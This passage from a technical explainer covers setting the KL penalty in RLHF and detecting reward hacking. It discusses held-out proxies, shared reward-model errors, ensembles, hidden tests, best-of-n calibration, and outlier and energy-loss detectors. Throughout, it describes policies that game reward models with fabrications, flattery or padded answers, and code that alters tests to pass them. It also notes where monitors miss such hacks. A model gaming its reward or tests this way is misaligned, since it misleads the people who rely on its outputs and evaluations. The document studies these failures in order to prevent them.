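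| Held-out score for a fabrication | Selected λ | True return |
|---|---|---|
| −4 (correct) | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 1 or more | as small as possible | −4.00 |

The held-out proxy can be wrong by three points and still lead to a good choice, but rating fabrications below helpful answers isn't enough. At 0.5 it rates them lower, and the selected policy is still worse than the base policy.

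Hand-written proxies can be held out in the same way. A designer who trains on average speed in the traffic simulator could hold out the longest wait on the ramp, which would immediately reveal the parked car blocking it. The number of cars that get through per hour would be a poor choice, because most of those cars are on the highway and a blocked ramp helps them.

### Why held-out prompts are not enough

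Scoring new prompts with the same reward model detects memorisation but not over-optimisation, so it is no substitute for a second proxy.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) saved versions of a model during training at the AI company Anthropic. They scored each version's responses to held-out prompts with the training reward model and converted the scores into predicted ratings. These predictions were well above the ratings the versions earned when crowdworkers compared their responses.

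Errors in the reward model explained only part of the gap. On the held-out prompts, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the crowdworkers' tests the models being compared wrote every reply. When Bai and colleagues used the same reward model to score the crowdworkers' actual conversations, much of the gap disappeared. A held-out proxy can mislead in the same way if it scores a policy in situations unlike those the policy will face in use.

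### Splitting the preference data

In an early experiment in the same paper, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons into two equal halves and trained one set of reward models on each. They then trained policies against models from the first half and scored the policies with models from the second.

The reward models and the policies each came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, while in the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. All seven held-out reward models scored every policy throughout training.

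The training and held-out scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that the training score was higher, which Bai and colleagues took as a sign that the policy was exploiting its reward model. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored badly on the largest held-out model. Larger held-out models also showed bigger differences between policies, but part of this could come from differences in the models' scales, because Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's average score without adjusting for its spread.

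The experiment tested robustness, and they did not use it to choose λ. Their λ was 0.001 and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually below 0.1. On their scale, people should prefer a response that scores 0.1 higher 52.5% of the time. They suspected the penalty might be unnecessary. In runs like these, a held-out score can help choose how long to train, rather than λ.

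When the training and held-out scores separate, some of the gain in the training score is false, but the policy may still be improving. A designer deciding when to stop should therefore look for a fall in the held-out score, not just a gap between the two. Detecting a fall requires a longer run and enough prompts to distinguish it from noise.

Splitting the data reduces a reward model's accuracy only slightly. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula for how accurately their reward models predicted people's choices about helpfulness, and it implies that halving the data lowers accuracy by about one percentage point at most. After choosing a coefficient, a team could train a final reward model on all the data. It would then have to carry over λ/σ instead of λ, since the new model's scores may have a different spread, and assume that the new model fails at about the same point as the old one.

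The main weakness is that the same crowdworkers judged the same kinds of conversation for both halves of the data, and both reward models were trained in the same way. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive because the two models may share failures.

### How shared errors mislead

A simple calculation shows what shared failures do. Suppose the true reward of a response is normally distributed with variance 1. Each of two proxies adds an error with variance 1, and the errors have correlation ρ with each other. Now take responses whose training-proxy score is t. Their averages are

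true reward = 0.5 t

held-out score = 0.5 (1 + ρ) t

Suppose that, on average, half of a high training score t reflects the true reward and half is error. The accuracy of the held-out score then depends on ρ, the correlation between the errors of the training and held-out proxies. If ρ = 0, the held-out score averages 0.5t, which matches the true reward. If ρ = 0.5, it averages 0.75t, which is 50% too high. If ρ = 1, it equals the training score and adds no information.

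The two proxies' scores differ by 0.5(1 − ρ)t, but the training proxy's actual error is 0.5t. At ρ = 0.5, a designer who treats the difference as the whole error therefore underestimates the error by half.

This example has no reward hacking, since the true reward always rises with t. To see how shared errors affect the choice of λ, we need a true return that peaks. Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n sampling has one. The true gain is d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the training proxy's gain is a·d. The straight line is realistic for much of training, because Bai and colleagues found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to d. The training proxy's error is then b·d². If the held-out proxy makes a share ρ of that error, its gain is

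a·d − (1 − ρ) · b·d²

This peaks at d = a / (2b(1 − ρ)), while the true gain peaks at a/(2b). Any positive ρ therefore makes the designer optimise too far.

| ρ | KL at the held-out peak, relative to the true peak | Share of the best true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0× | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1.6× | 94% |
| 0.3 | 2.0× | 82% |
| 0.4 | 2.8× | 56% |
| 0.5 | 4.0× | 0% |
| 0.6 | 6.3× | −125% |

A small overlap removes little of the improvement, but at ρ = 0.5 no improvement remains, and above that, choosing by the held-out score gives a policy that hacks the reward. This limit depends on the shape of the curve, and is about 0.25 for the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, with a true peak at a KL divergence of 50.

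### Why agreement cannot reveal shared errors

Knowing ρ would help, but it can't be estimated from the two sets of scores alone. In the normal example with ρ = 0.5, each proxy has variance 2 and their covariance is 1.5. Suppose instead that the true reward has variance 1.5 and each proxy has an independent error with variance 0.5. The variances and covariance are the same, so no analysis of the scores could distinguish the two cases. Yet responses with a training score of t have an average true reward of 0.5t in the first case and 0.75t in the second.

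Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by all judges cannot be detected from their scores alone, for any number of judges. If every judge overrates a response by the same amount, the scores are the same as if the response were that much better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence about quality or an assumption about how the judges err.

Shared errors also bias a method of estimating r without labels. If two proxies are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the correlation between them is r², so a designer could take its square root and use the result in Laidlaw and colleagues' formula for λ. If the proxies share errors, this estimate of r is too high and the penalty is too weak. For example, when r = 0.71 and the errors have correlation ρ = 0.5, the correlation between the proxies is 0.75. The designer would estimate r as 0.87 and set λ = 0.5σ, but the actual r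 requires λ = 0.71σ.

### Making the second proxy different

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein et al. (2023) trained several reward models on the same preference data, varying only the random seeds. Optimising a policy against one model sometimes failed to improve its score under another. Even a second model trained on the same data can therefore expose errors that arise by chance during training.

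Eisenstein and colleagues found that combined reward models generalised better when their seeds differed in pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from general text) than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But some forms of reward hacking remained because all the models made similar errors. For example, if the annotators prefer long answers, every model trained on their choices can learn to score them higher.

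Where possible, a held-out proxy should come from a different source than the training proxy, such as other annotators, another base model or another kind of measurement. It can be noisier than the training proxy because independent random errors average out. If the held-out error has a standard deviation of 3 per response, its average over 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of about 0.1. But a consistent bias towards long answers doesn't average out, however many prompts the designer uses.

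A different origin does not guarantee a useful score. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On open-ended prompts, a designer would therefore select quite different responses depending on the judge. If the judges' errors were independent, the negative correlation would mean that at least one judge tends to score better responses lower, and the designer would need outside evidence to find out which.

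### A second judge for individual runs

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was the second judge in Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment and produced the win rates mentioned earlier. It compared the trained policies' responses with the base policy's, for five training runs at each penalty's best coefficient.

| Penalty | λ | Median win rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | 0.0008 | 52.8% | 52.0% | 54.0% |
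| KL | 0.025 | 51.5% | 11.9% | 53.8% |

The failed KL run was much less visible in the scores from the reward model that stood in for the true reward. Across the five KL runs, those scores had a median of 16.81 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so none can have been below about 16.0. The base policy scored 16.37, and policies trained with no penalty scored 9.16. Perhaps the reward model's scores did not reflect most of the failure. Alternatively, the failed policy may have been slightly worse on nearly every prompt, which would lower the win rate a lot but the average score only a little.

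This is a good reason to apply a held-out proxy to each finished policy and not only to each coefficient. A designer who did this would have discarded the failed run and kept one of the other four. The best KL run and the best χ² run differ by only 0.2 percentage points, so a second judge would have removed most of KL's practical disadvantage at this coefficient, though the designer would still have had to do the extra runs.

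The small differences deserve less weight because these comparisons used AlpacaEval, whose standard set has 805 prompts. At that size, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between the two medians. The judge also scored only coefficients that the reward model had already selected, so the results don't show which coefficient the judge would have scored highest in the full sweep.

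A held-out judge can also show that no coefficient in a range is acceptable, as in the judge experiment described earlier, so the base policy should always be among the candidates.

A judge can also compare penalties with other safeguards. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), the researchers stopped training a 7-billion-parameter model when an automatic detector indicated reward hacking. This did better than a KL penalty in GPT-4's comparisons on two sets of prompts. However, the researchers also used GPT-4 to identify hacked responses, so if it overlooks some kind of hacking, both the identification and the comparison will miss it.

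### Hidden tests

For code and mathematics, the held-out proxy can be an automated test. A designer can reward a model for passing one set of tests and keep another set hidden. A program that only returns the expected answers to the visible tests will then earn full reward in training but fail the hidden tests.

Ackermann and colleagues trained models on GSM8K against a language-model judge, and they could have used an exact check of the answers as the hidden test. The larger model's accuracy with and without a KL penalty differed so much that checking twenty problems would probably have been enough to tell the two settings apart.

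Exact tests can also be far better than learned judges at choosing between individual answers. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model attempt each GSM8K problem 32 times and used judges to select one attempt. The model was right on only about 3% of attempts. On 120 test problems, the results were:

| Method of selection | Correct answers selected |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| Average of five judges | 10.0% |
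| Perfect selection | 36.7% |

The judges improved on a random choice but missed most of the correct answers available. With so few problems, the 95% interval for the five-judge average runs from 5.0% to 15.8%, so the two judge-based methods are hard to tell apart. Both fall short of perfect selection by much more than this uncertainty.

A hidden test needs a suitable level of difficulty. Afrin and Shihab also tried HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests, but their 1.5-billion-parameter model passed none of the test suites. When every output scores zero, the test can't rank them. Low pass rates also require large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between policies that succeed 3% and 4% of the time, the designer needs about 5,300 attempts from each.

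Hidden tests can also share errors with visible ones. If one person writes both sets and forgets to check what happens when a file is missing, a program that deletes the user's data in that case can still pass every test. Randomly splitting one set of tests into visible and hidden parts catches memorised answers, but not a requirement that the whole set omits. A second author working from the original specification is more likely to notice the omission. The designer should also run the hidden tests in a fresh environment, because a program that can alter the testing software could pass both sets without solving the problem.

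An exact test can help measure how much error the judges share. Afrin and Shihab propose a guarantee that uses two outside measures of quality, such as an exact test and a judge from another family. For two responses to the same prompt, their method compares the difference in the judges' average score with the difference in each outside measure, which gives two discrepancies. If the outside measures have unrelated errors, the product of these discrepancies, averaged over many prompts, estimates the variance of the judges' combined error.

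On GSM8K with 80 pairs of responses, the typical estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling uncertainty was about 0.61, so the guarantee was valid but too loose to be useful. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. Collecting that many is feasible if a computer can check the answers, but unrealistic if a physician has to check them.

### Using the held-out proxy repeatedly

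Selection is a form of optimisation, so a held-out proxy gradually loses its value as a team uses it. Afrin and Shihab give a limit for this effect. If a designer chooses the highest-scoring of K candidates, the proxy overstates the winner by at most

√(2v · log K)

on average, apart from any error that is the same for all the candidates. Here v describes the spread of the proxy's errors across candidates, and the formula assumes that very large errors are rare, as they are in a normal distribution.

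Choosing among 900 policies instead of nine raises the limit by only 76%. A held-out proxy can therefore be useful even if it is no better than the training proxy, because choosing among nine policies exploits its errors much less than millions of training updates would.

The formula also covers searches in which earlier results influence later candidates, but only if the proxy's errors on each new candidate remain centred on zero and no more spread out, given what the team has already seen. That assumption can easily fail. Suppose a team notices that policies with longer answers get better held-out scores, and changes its prompts, training data and reward model in ways that make answers longer. Each change may look like an improvement, but the team is now optimising for the held-out proxy's bias towards length.

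As a precaution, a team can keep a third proxy and use it only once, to compare the final policy with the base policy. If the final policy does well on the second proxy and badly on the third, the team has probably exploited the second. If the team then uses the third proxy to choose a replacement policy, it should not report the replacement's score on that proxy as an independent check.

### Putting the extra proxies into training

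A designer with several proxies could instead train against all of them together, as an *ensemble*. For J proxies whose errors each have variance 1 and correlation ρ with one another, the error of the average score has variance

1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J

Adding proxies removes the errors they don't share, but the variance never falls below ρ. For the earlier normal example, the next table shows the true gain from selecting responses by the average score, as a share of the gain from selecting by the true reward.

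| Number of proxies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 82% | 76% |
| 5 | 91% | 79% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 82% |

With ρ = 0.5, any number of proxies is equivalent to at most two independent ones. In tests with real judges, Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. That figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel.

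Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that an ensemble was almost always better than a single reward model. They combined the ensemble's scores by taking either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In reinforcement learning, both methods reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. At every KL coefficient they tried, both methods finished with a gold score at least as high as a single model's.

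An ensemble can therefore reduce the harm from a poor choice of λ, but the designer still has to choose λ. Penalising disagreement between members adds another coefficient to choose, and the penalty has no effect on a response that every member overrates by the same amount.

Liu and colleagues included an ensemble in their language-model comparison. They fine-tuned one 70-million-parameter model five times with different seeds and averaged the scores.

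| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −0.29 | 15.97 |
| Ensemble | −0.17 | 16.12 |
| Max-min | −0.21 | 16.32 |
| ORPO | −0.23 | 16.51 |

The ensemble improved on the base policy by 0.15, less than half as much as max-min. Ranking the three trained policies by proxy return exactly reverses their ranking by true return, so selecting by proxy return would have kept the weakest. Liu and colleagues conclude that an ensemble alone is not enough. Their result is not strong evidence against ensembles in general, because the members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and Eisenstein and colleagues found such ensembles less effective. Liu and colleagues also note that their method can be combined with any better proxy.

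A designer who puts every proxy into the ensemble has none left for choosing λ. In the normal example with ρ = 0.5, moving a second proxy from selection to training raises the true gain only from 71% to 76%, which may be worth less than keeping that proxy to detect when the penalty is too weak. If the proxies come from different sources, it makes sense to train on the ones that resemble each other, since averaging removes their chance errors, and to hold out the one that differs most.

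## Small trusted samples and warning signs

A few trusted judgements of the trained policies' outputs can reveal an error that two proxies share, which comparing the proxies' scores would miss. Unlike labels collected to estimate r, these judgements cover the behaviour that training produced. They are expensive, so it is useful to know how few are enough and whether cheaper warning signs can replace them.

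### Human ratings of trained policies

OpenAI used human ratings to tune the KL coefficient for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, for models trained with different coefficients. Ratings were highest at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. OpenAI used 0.02 for models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The appendix that reports the sweep doesn't give the number of ratings for each coefficient.

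The sweep had failures both above and below the best coefficient. But the ratings were not fully independent of the proxy, because the team of about 40 contractors who did the main evaluations had also supplied the comparisons that trained the reward model. The ratings and the reward model could therefore share errors.

RLHF had also made the models worse at some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage. In a second sweep, Ouyang and colleagues raised the KL coefficient for the 1.3-billion-parameter model as high as 2, a hundred times the usual value, without fully restoring the lost performance. Mixing pretraining text into the training greatly reduced the problem. A designer who sees a loss on one trusted measure should therefore not assume that some value of λ will repair it.

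### How many judgements a comparison needs

Suppose a grader compares two policies' responses to the same prompts, and one policy really is better on slightly more than half of them. The table gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Share of prompts on which the better policy wins | Perfect grader | Typical InstructGPT labeller |
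|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30 | 70 |
| 60% | 190 | 430 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,700 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 10,900 |

The last column uses the 72.6% rate at which labellers agreed with one another in Ouyang and colleagues' study. If their mistakes are independent and equally frequent, each labeller picks the better response about 84% of the time. A policy that is better on 55% of prompts then wins only 53.4% of the ratings, so the designer needs more than twice as many ratings as with error-free labellers.

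A small sample will usually reveal a disastrous policy. The failed KL run in Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment won 11.9% of comparisons with the base policy. In ten comparisons, such a policy would win two or fewer about 89% of the time, compared with only 5% for a policy as good as the base. Small advantages are much harder to confirm. The best χ² runs had a median win rate of 52.8%, and confirming an advantage of that size would take about 2,500 error-free judgements.

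If one coefficient produces the better output in 52% of comparisons and another in 48%, a designer with 100 perfect judgements would pick the better coefficient only about 66% of the time. Picking the wrong one usually matters little because it is only slightly worse. It matters more if that coefficient causes rare but serious failures, which 100 comparisons would probably miss.

### Calibrating best-of-n

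Labels go further when the designer is choosing n for best-of-n sampling, where a larger n has a similar effect to a weaker penalty. Every possible output comes from the base policy, so the same labelled samples can be used to evaluate every n. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, turn this into an algorithm called HedgeTune:

1. Sample responses from the base policy, and give each one a proxy score and a trusted score.
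2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the samples, from 0 to 1.
3. Write T(u) for the average true reward at percentile u. The highest of n random percentiles has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the true return of best-of-n is ∫ T(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.
4. Find the n at which this return stops rising, by solving ∫ T(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, and round it.

They call the solution the *hacking threshold*. In the earlier example with evasive, helpful and fabricated answers, the threshold is n = 9, where the true return is 0.95. The policy does worse than the base policy once n reaches 129.

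The true return can have both a peak and a trough as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues also give a theorem that it has at most one peak or trough, whatever the true reward. Suppose the true reward is 0 for responses below the 40th percentile of the proxy, 1 from there to the 90th, 0 from there to the 99.9th, and 1 above that. The true return reaches 0.67 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at about n = 45, and passes 0.67 again at about n = 1,100. The theorem does hold if T(u) changes direction at most once, but a designer can't be sure of that and should plot the whole curve instead of accepting the first solution.

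The number of trusted scores HedgeTune needs grows with n, because best-of-n mostly selects responses from the top of the proxy's range. If 200 trusted scores are spread evenly over the base policy's responses, they estimate the return of best-of-10 about as precisely as 38 scores on best-of-10's own outputs would. For best-of-100, they are about as precise as four scores on its own outputs.

Rare errors make this worse. In the three-answer example, 200 labelled responses have an 82% chance of including no fabrications, and if they include none, the estimated curve rises forever. But proxy scores need almost no effort to compute, so the designer could draw 5,000 responses and label only the ten with the highest scores. About five of those would be fabrications.

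The experiments used far more than a small sample. In one, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and constructed a true reward that equalled the proxy except among the highest-scoring responses, where it fell as the proxy rose. They also tested *soft best-of-n*, which picks one of the n responses at random, favouring high scores to a degree set by a temperature. When the true reward fell in this way for the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with the right temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

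The other experiment used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, about ten million in all, and took its trusted scores from a gold reward model, AlpacaRM. For practical use, the paper suggests a language-model judge or a reward model too expensive to run routinely. Either would be a held-out proxy, which may share errors with the proxy being optimised.

### Why the setting may not transfer to training

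Khalaf and colleagues describe *best-of-Poisson*, a variant of best-of-n that draws n at random for each prompt, as an approximation to RLHF at sampling time. If the proxy's scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base policy is at most 0.007 above the minimum possible for the same proxy return. This suggests calibrating a sampling method on labelled responses and then training a policy to the same KL divergence, for example with an adaptive controller.

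The three-answer example shows how this can go wrong. The best-of-9 policy has a KL divergence of 0.86 and a true return of 0.95. A KL-penalised policy with the same divergence (λ = 0.475) has a true return of 0.24, below the base policy's 0.395. Best-of-n uses only the order of the proxy scores, so lowering a fabrication's score from 3 to 1.01 would not change the policy. The KL-penalised policy also depends on the size of the scores.

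Training on percentiles instead of raw scores would remove this particular mismatch. But Gao and colleagues found that the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning have different shapes, so true reward may peak at a different divergence for each method. The main experiments with HedgeTune only select among samples and don't train a policy at the calibrated setting.

### Calibrating a pool of models

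Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend HedgeTune to several models at once. Their method draws candidates from a reference model, scores them with every model in the pool and selects one by a weighted sum of the scores. With one base policy and one proxy, it approximates sampling from

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^α · exp( b · P(y) )

At α = 1, this is the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with b = 1/λ. The algorithm adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to maximise the average true reward on a set of calibration questions. The weights can be negative, which is useful when a proxy is wrong so often that its low scores indicate the right answer.

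In a test on multiple-choice science questions, the researchers built a synthetic proxy whose accuracy they could control, calibrated on 200 questions, and tested on the other 4,041. When the proxy's accuracy fell to about 40% or below, roughly the level of random guessing, a version restricted to α = 1 and b ≥ 0 set b to zero and returned the base policy. The 200 answers were therefore enough to produce the right response to a useless proxy.

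The GSM8K experiment pooled four small language models and used each model's average log-probability per token as its score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over pools of 20 to 200 candidates. The best-of-n column uses whichever score worked best.

| Model writing the candidates | No selection | Best-of-n | Calibrated pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
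| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Calibration helped in three cases, by up to about three points over a baseline picked with hindsight, and made almost no difference in the fourth. The trusted sample was again 200 questions, but each had up to 200 candidates, so the algorithm could use as many as 40,000 trusted scores. Producing that many scores takes little effort when a program can compare each candidate with a known answer, but a physician would have to read every candidate.

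Wang and colleagues also tested the method only at the sampling stage, and a b chosen there is unlikely to be safe for training. In the three-answer example, only 18% of 200-candidate pools contain a fabrication, so sampling returns one at most 18% of the time, even with a very large b. Training with the same large b would make the fabrication more probable until the policy produced almost nothing else.

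### Outliers in the reward model

A designer with no trusted scores might look for signs of hacking in the models themselves. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* builds its early-stopping detector from a reward model that compresses each response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. The reward model is trained so that the vector predicts people's preferences but keeps little other information about the response.

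The detector compares each new response with responses from the base policy:

1. Calculate the mean m and covariance matrix Σ of the base policy's vectors.
2. For a new response with vector v, calculate the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, (v − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − m). This counts a deviation as larger if the base policy varies little in that direction.
3. If the base policy's vectors are normally distributed, this number follows a chi-squared distribution (which is separate from the chi-squared divergence). Flag the response if a value that high would occur less than 1% of the time. With 128 numbers, the cutoff is about 168, compared with an average of 128.
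4. Report the share of responses flagged.

The share of outliers stayed low early in training, then rose sharply when the policy began to exploit an ordinary reward model. Across four language models and 15 datasets, most responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked were outliers. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal vectors did not reliably correspond to hacking, so a designer would have to retrain an existing reward model to use this detector.

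The researchers used the share of responses flagged as outliers to choose two coefficients for a 7-billion-parameter model. One sets how strongly the reward model compresses its inputs, and the other, γ, scales the Mahalanobis distance penalty that replaces the KL penalty. For both coefficients, outliers increased late in training at values below 0.1 and stayed rare at 0.1 and above. The researchers chose 0.1 for both because stronger compression could have removed useful information about people's preferences, and a larger γ would have left the policy less freedom to explore.

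This is partly circular for γ, because the penalty acts on the same distance that the detector measures. A large enough γ will always keep the flagged share low, even if the policy has learned nothing useful. The flagged share can therefore show that a coefficient is too small but not that it is too large. The support for 0.1 as the best value comes from a separate sweep, in which GPT-4 judged the trained models' responses and also favoured 0.1. The same procedure would be less circular for an ordinary KL penalty, where the designer could lower λ until outliers became more common.

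The 1% cutoff is a statistical convention, set without using the true reward. But GPT-4 supplied the evidence that outliers are hacks, and it judged both the sweep and the final comparisons. Its instructions for identifying hacks list severe repetition, needless refusal and straying from the question. One example is an answer about Christmas traditions that ends in a long series of good wishes.

A confident fabrication fits none of these descriptions, and it might not move the vector either. If the people who compared responses couldn't tell true claims from false ones, training didn't push the reward model to keep that information. Flattery that resembles the base policy's ordinary politeness could go unnoticed for the same reason. The detector can also raise false alarms, since a policy that learns a better style of answer also moves away from the base policy.

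### Energy loss

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, look for signs of hacking in the policy's internal values. For each token a language model produces, its final layer turns one list of numbers into another. The *energy loss* is the sum of the absolute values going in minus the sum of those coming out, averaged over the tokens of the response. If the sums average 900 going in and 700 coming out, the energy loss is 200.

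Energy loss rose gradually during reinforcement learning in all the models tested, and it rose most for responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked. One partial explanation is a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, higher energy loss lowers the upper limit on how much information a response can carry about the prompt. Lowering this limit doesn't necessarily make a response less relevant, and a relevant response can still be false. A fabricated answer to a medical question or praise for a user's bad business plan may depend closely on the prompt, and in such cases the theorem gives no reason to expect a change in energy loss.

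The definition says that an "excessive" increase indicates hacking but sets no numerical threshold. Instead of choosing one, Miao and colleagues subtract a penalty from the proxy reward:

P(y) − η · | energy loss of the base policy − energy loss of the new policy |

With GPT-4 as the judge, this penalty did better than a KL penalty on all four datasets for an 8-billion-parameter model. On helpfulness prompts it won 59% of comparisons and lost 11%, with the rest tied. On harmlessness prompts it won 46% and lost 21%.

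The designer now has to choose η instead of λ. Multiplying every proxy reward by ten still requires a coefficient ten times as large, and η also depends on the scale of the model's internal numbers, which differs between models. A signal also stops being an independent warning once it is part of the training objective. Training will keep energy loss steady whether or not it also stops the hacking.

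### Cutoffs for unfamiliar behaviour

A *behaviour-supported penalty* uses a cutoff instead of a gradually increasing penalty. It gives the lowest possible value to any output that is too unlikely under the base policy, or under the data that trained the reward model, and leaves the proxy reward for all other outputs unchanged. The cutoff depends only on an output's probability, so applying it doesn't require the true reward.

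In the three-answer example, the base probability is 0.001 for the fabrication and 0.399 for the helpful answer. Any cutoff between these values gives a policy that always answers helpfully, with a true return of 1.00, which is better than any of the penalties discussed so far. With a cutoff just below 0.001, the policy always fabricates and the true return is −4.00. The range of good cutoffs is wide, but a cutoff outside it gives no protection, and finding the range requires knowing how rare the proxy's errors are.

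The cutoff is harder to set for language models because a response's probability shrinks with its length. If the cutoff applies to single tokens, every token can pass even though the whole response is very unlikely. For example, a response of 66 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of about one in a thousand. A cutoff on whole responses can exclude good long responses, since nearly every long response is extremely unlikely. Neither version helps with errors that the base policy makes frequently, such as Wahi's second example, where the proxy overrates the most common output.

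### A separate coefficient for each comparison

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It still has a KL coefficient. For a pair in which people preferred response w to response l, define the margin

m = log[ π(w)/π₀(w) ] − log[ π(l)/π₀(l) ]

DPO minimises −log σ(λm), where σ is here the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If a share p of people prefer w, the average loss is lowest at m = log[p/(1 − p)] / λ. For a fairly weak preference of p = 0.73, the best margin at λ = 0.1 is 9.9, which multiplies the odds of w over l by about 21,000. At λ = 0.5, the best margin multiplies them by about 7.

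This is a reason to vary the coefficient between pairs. A simple rule is

λᵢ = λ₀ · [ 1 + a · (mᵢ − m₀) ]

When a is positive, training becomes more cautious on pairs that the policy already separates easily. The rule uses only the policy's own probabilities, but the designer has to choose three numbers, λ₀, a and m₀, instead of one. If they choose them using human ratings or a gold model, the method relies on access to the true reward.

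The margin measures how strongly the policy has learned a preference, not whether the preference is right. If annotators consistently choose flattering answers, those pairs look like reliable data. A model that learned to flatter could have the same margins as one that learned to give better answers, so the rule would set the same coefficients for both.

### Stopping by the tail of the scores

For best-of-n, a designer could also use the distribution of proxy scores to decide when to stop sampling. Suppose the distribution has an exponential tail, so that scores above a high threshold become e times rarer each time the threshold rises by s. The expected highest score then grows like s · log n, and one more sample adds about s/n. If s = 0.5 and a sample is worth drawing only if it adds at least 0.01 to the expected highest score, the designer should stop at about n = 50. With a heavier tail,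 the designer should draw more samples, because the next one might score far higher than any so far.

This rule saves computation but doesn't protect against reward hacking. According to the heavy-tail argument, the worst proxy errors occur in heavy tails, so a cautious designer might do the opposite and stop earlier when the tail is heavy. They would then have to choose a threshold for heaviness.

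Proxy scores alone can't determine the best n. Suppose the rare answer that scores 3 in the three-answer example were brilliant, with a true reward of 3, instead of a fabrication. The proxy scores would be the same, so any rule based only on them would stop at the same n. But the best n would change from 9 to as large as possible.

### Choosing the alarm level

A designer who replaces λ with a detector still has to decide when to act on it. The outlier method has a cutoff for flagging a single response, but its description of early stopping does not specify how many flagged responses should end a run.

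The three-answer example shows how much this figure can matter. Suppose training follows the idealised path, where stopping later is equivalent to weakening a KL penalty, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of normal responses. The table shows the policy when the alarm stops training.

| Alarm level (share flagged) | Share of fabrications the detector catches | Fabrications at stopping | True return |
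|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 0.53 |
| 10% | 80% | 11% | 0.29 |
| 5% | 20% | 21% | −0.15 |

The base policy's true return is 0.395, so only the first row avoids reward hacking. A designer would end up with a policy worse than the base policy by picking 10% instead of 5%, or by picking 5% but overestimating how many fabrications the detector catches. That catch rate depends on the kind of hack, and measuring it requires examples of hacks identified independently of the detector.

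A designer with 100 trusted judgements could use 50 on flagged responses and 50 on a random selection of the rest. The first 50 would give an estimate of how often flagged responses are actually hacks. If the second 50 contained no hacks, the designer could be 95% confident that hacks make up less than about 6% of unflagged responses. That bound is too loose to rule out the policy in the second row of the table, where fabrications make up about 2.5% of unflagged responses. For the policy in the third row, where they make up about 18%, the second 50 would usually include at least one fabrication.
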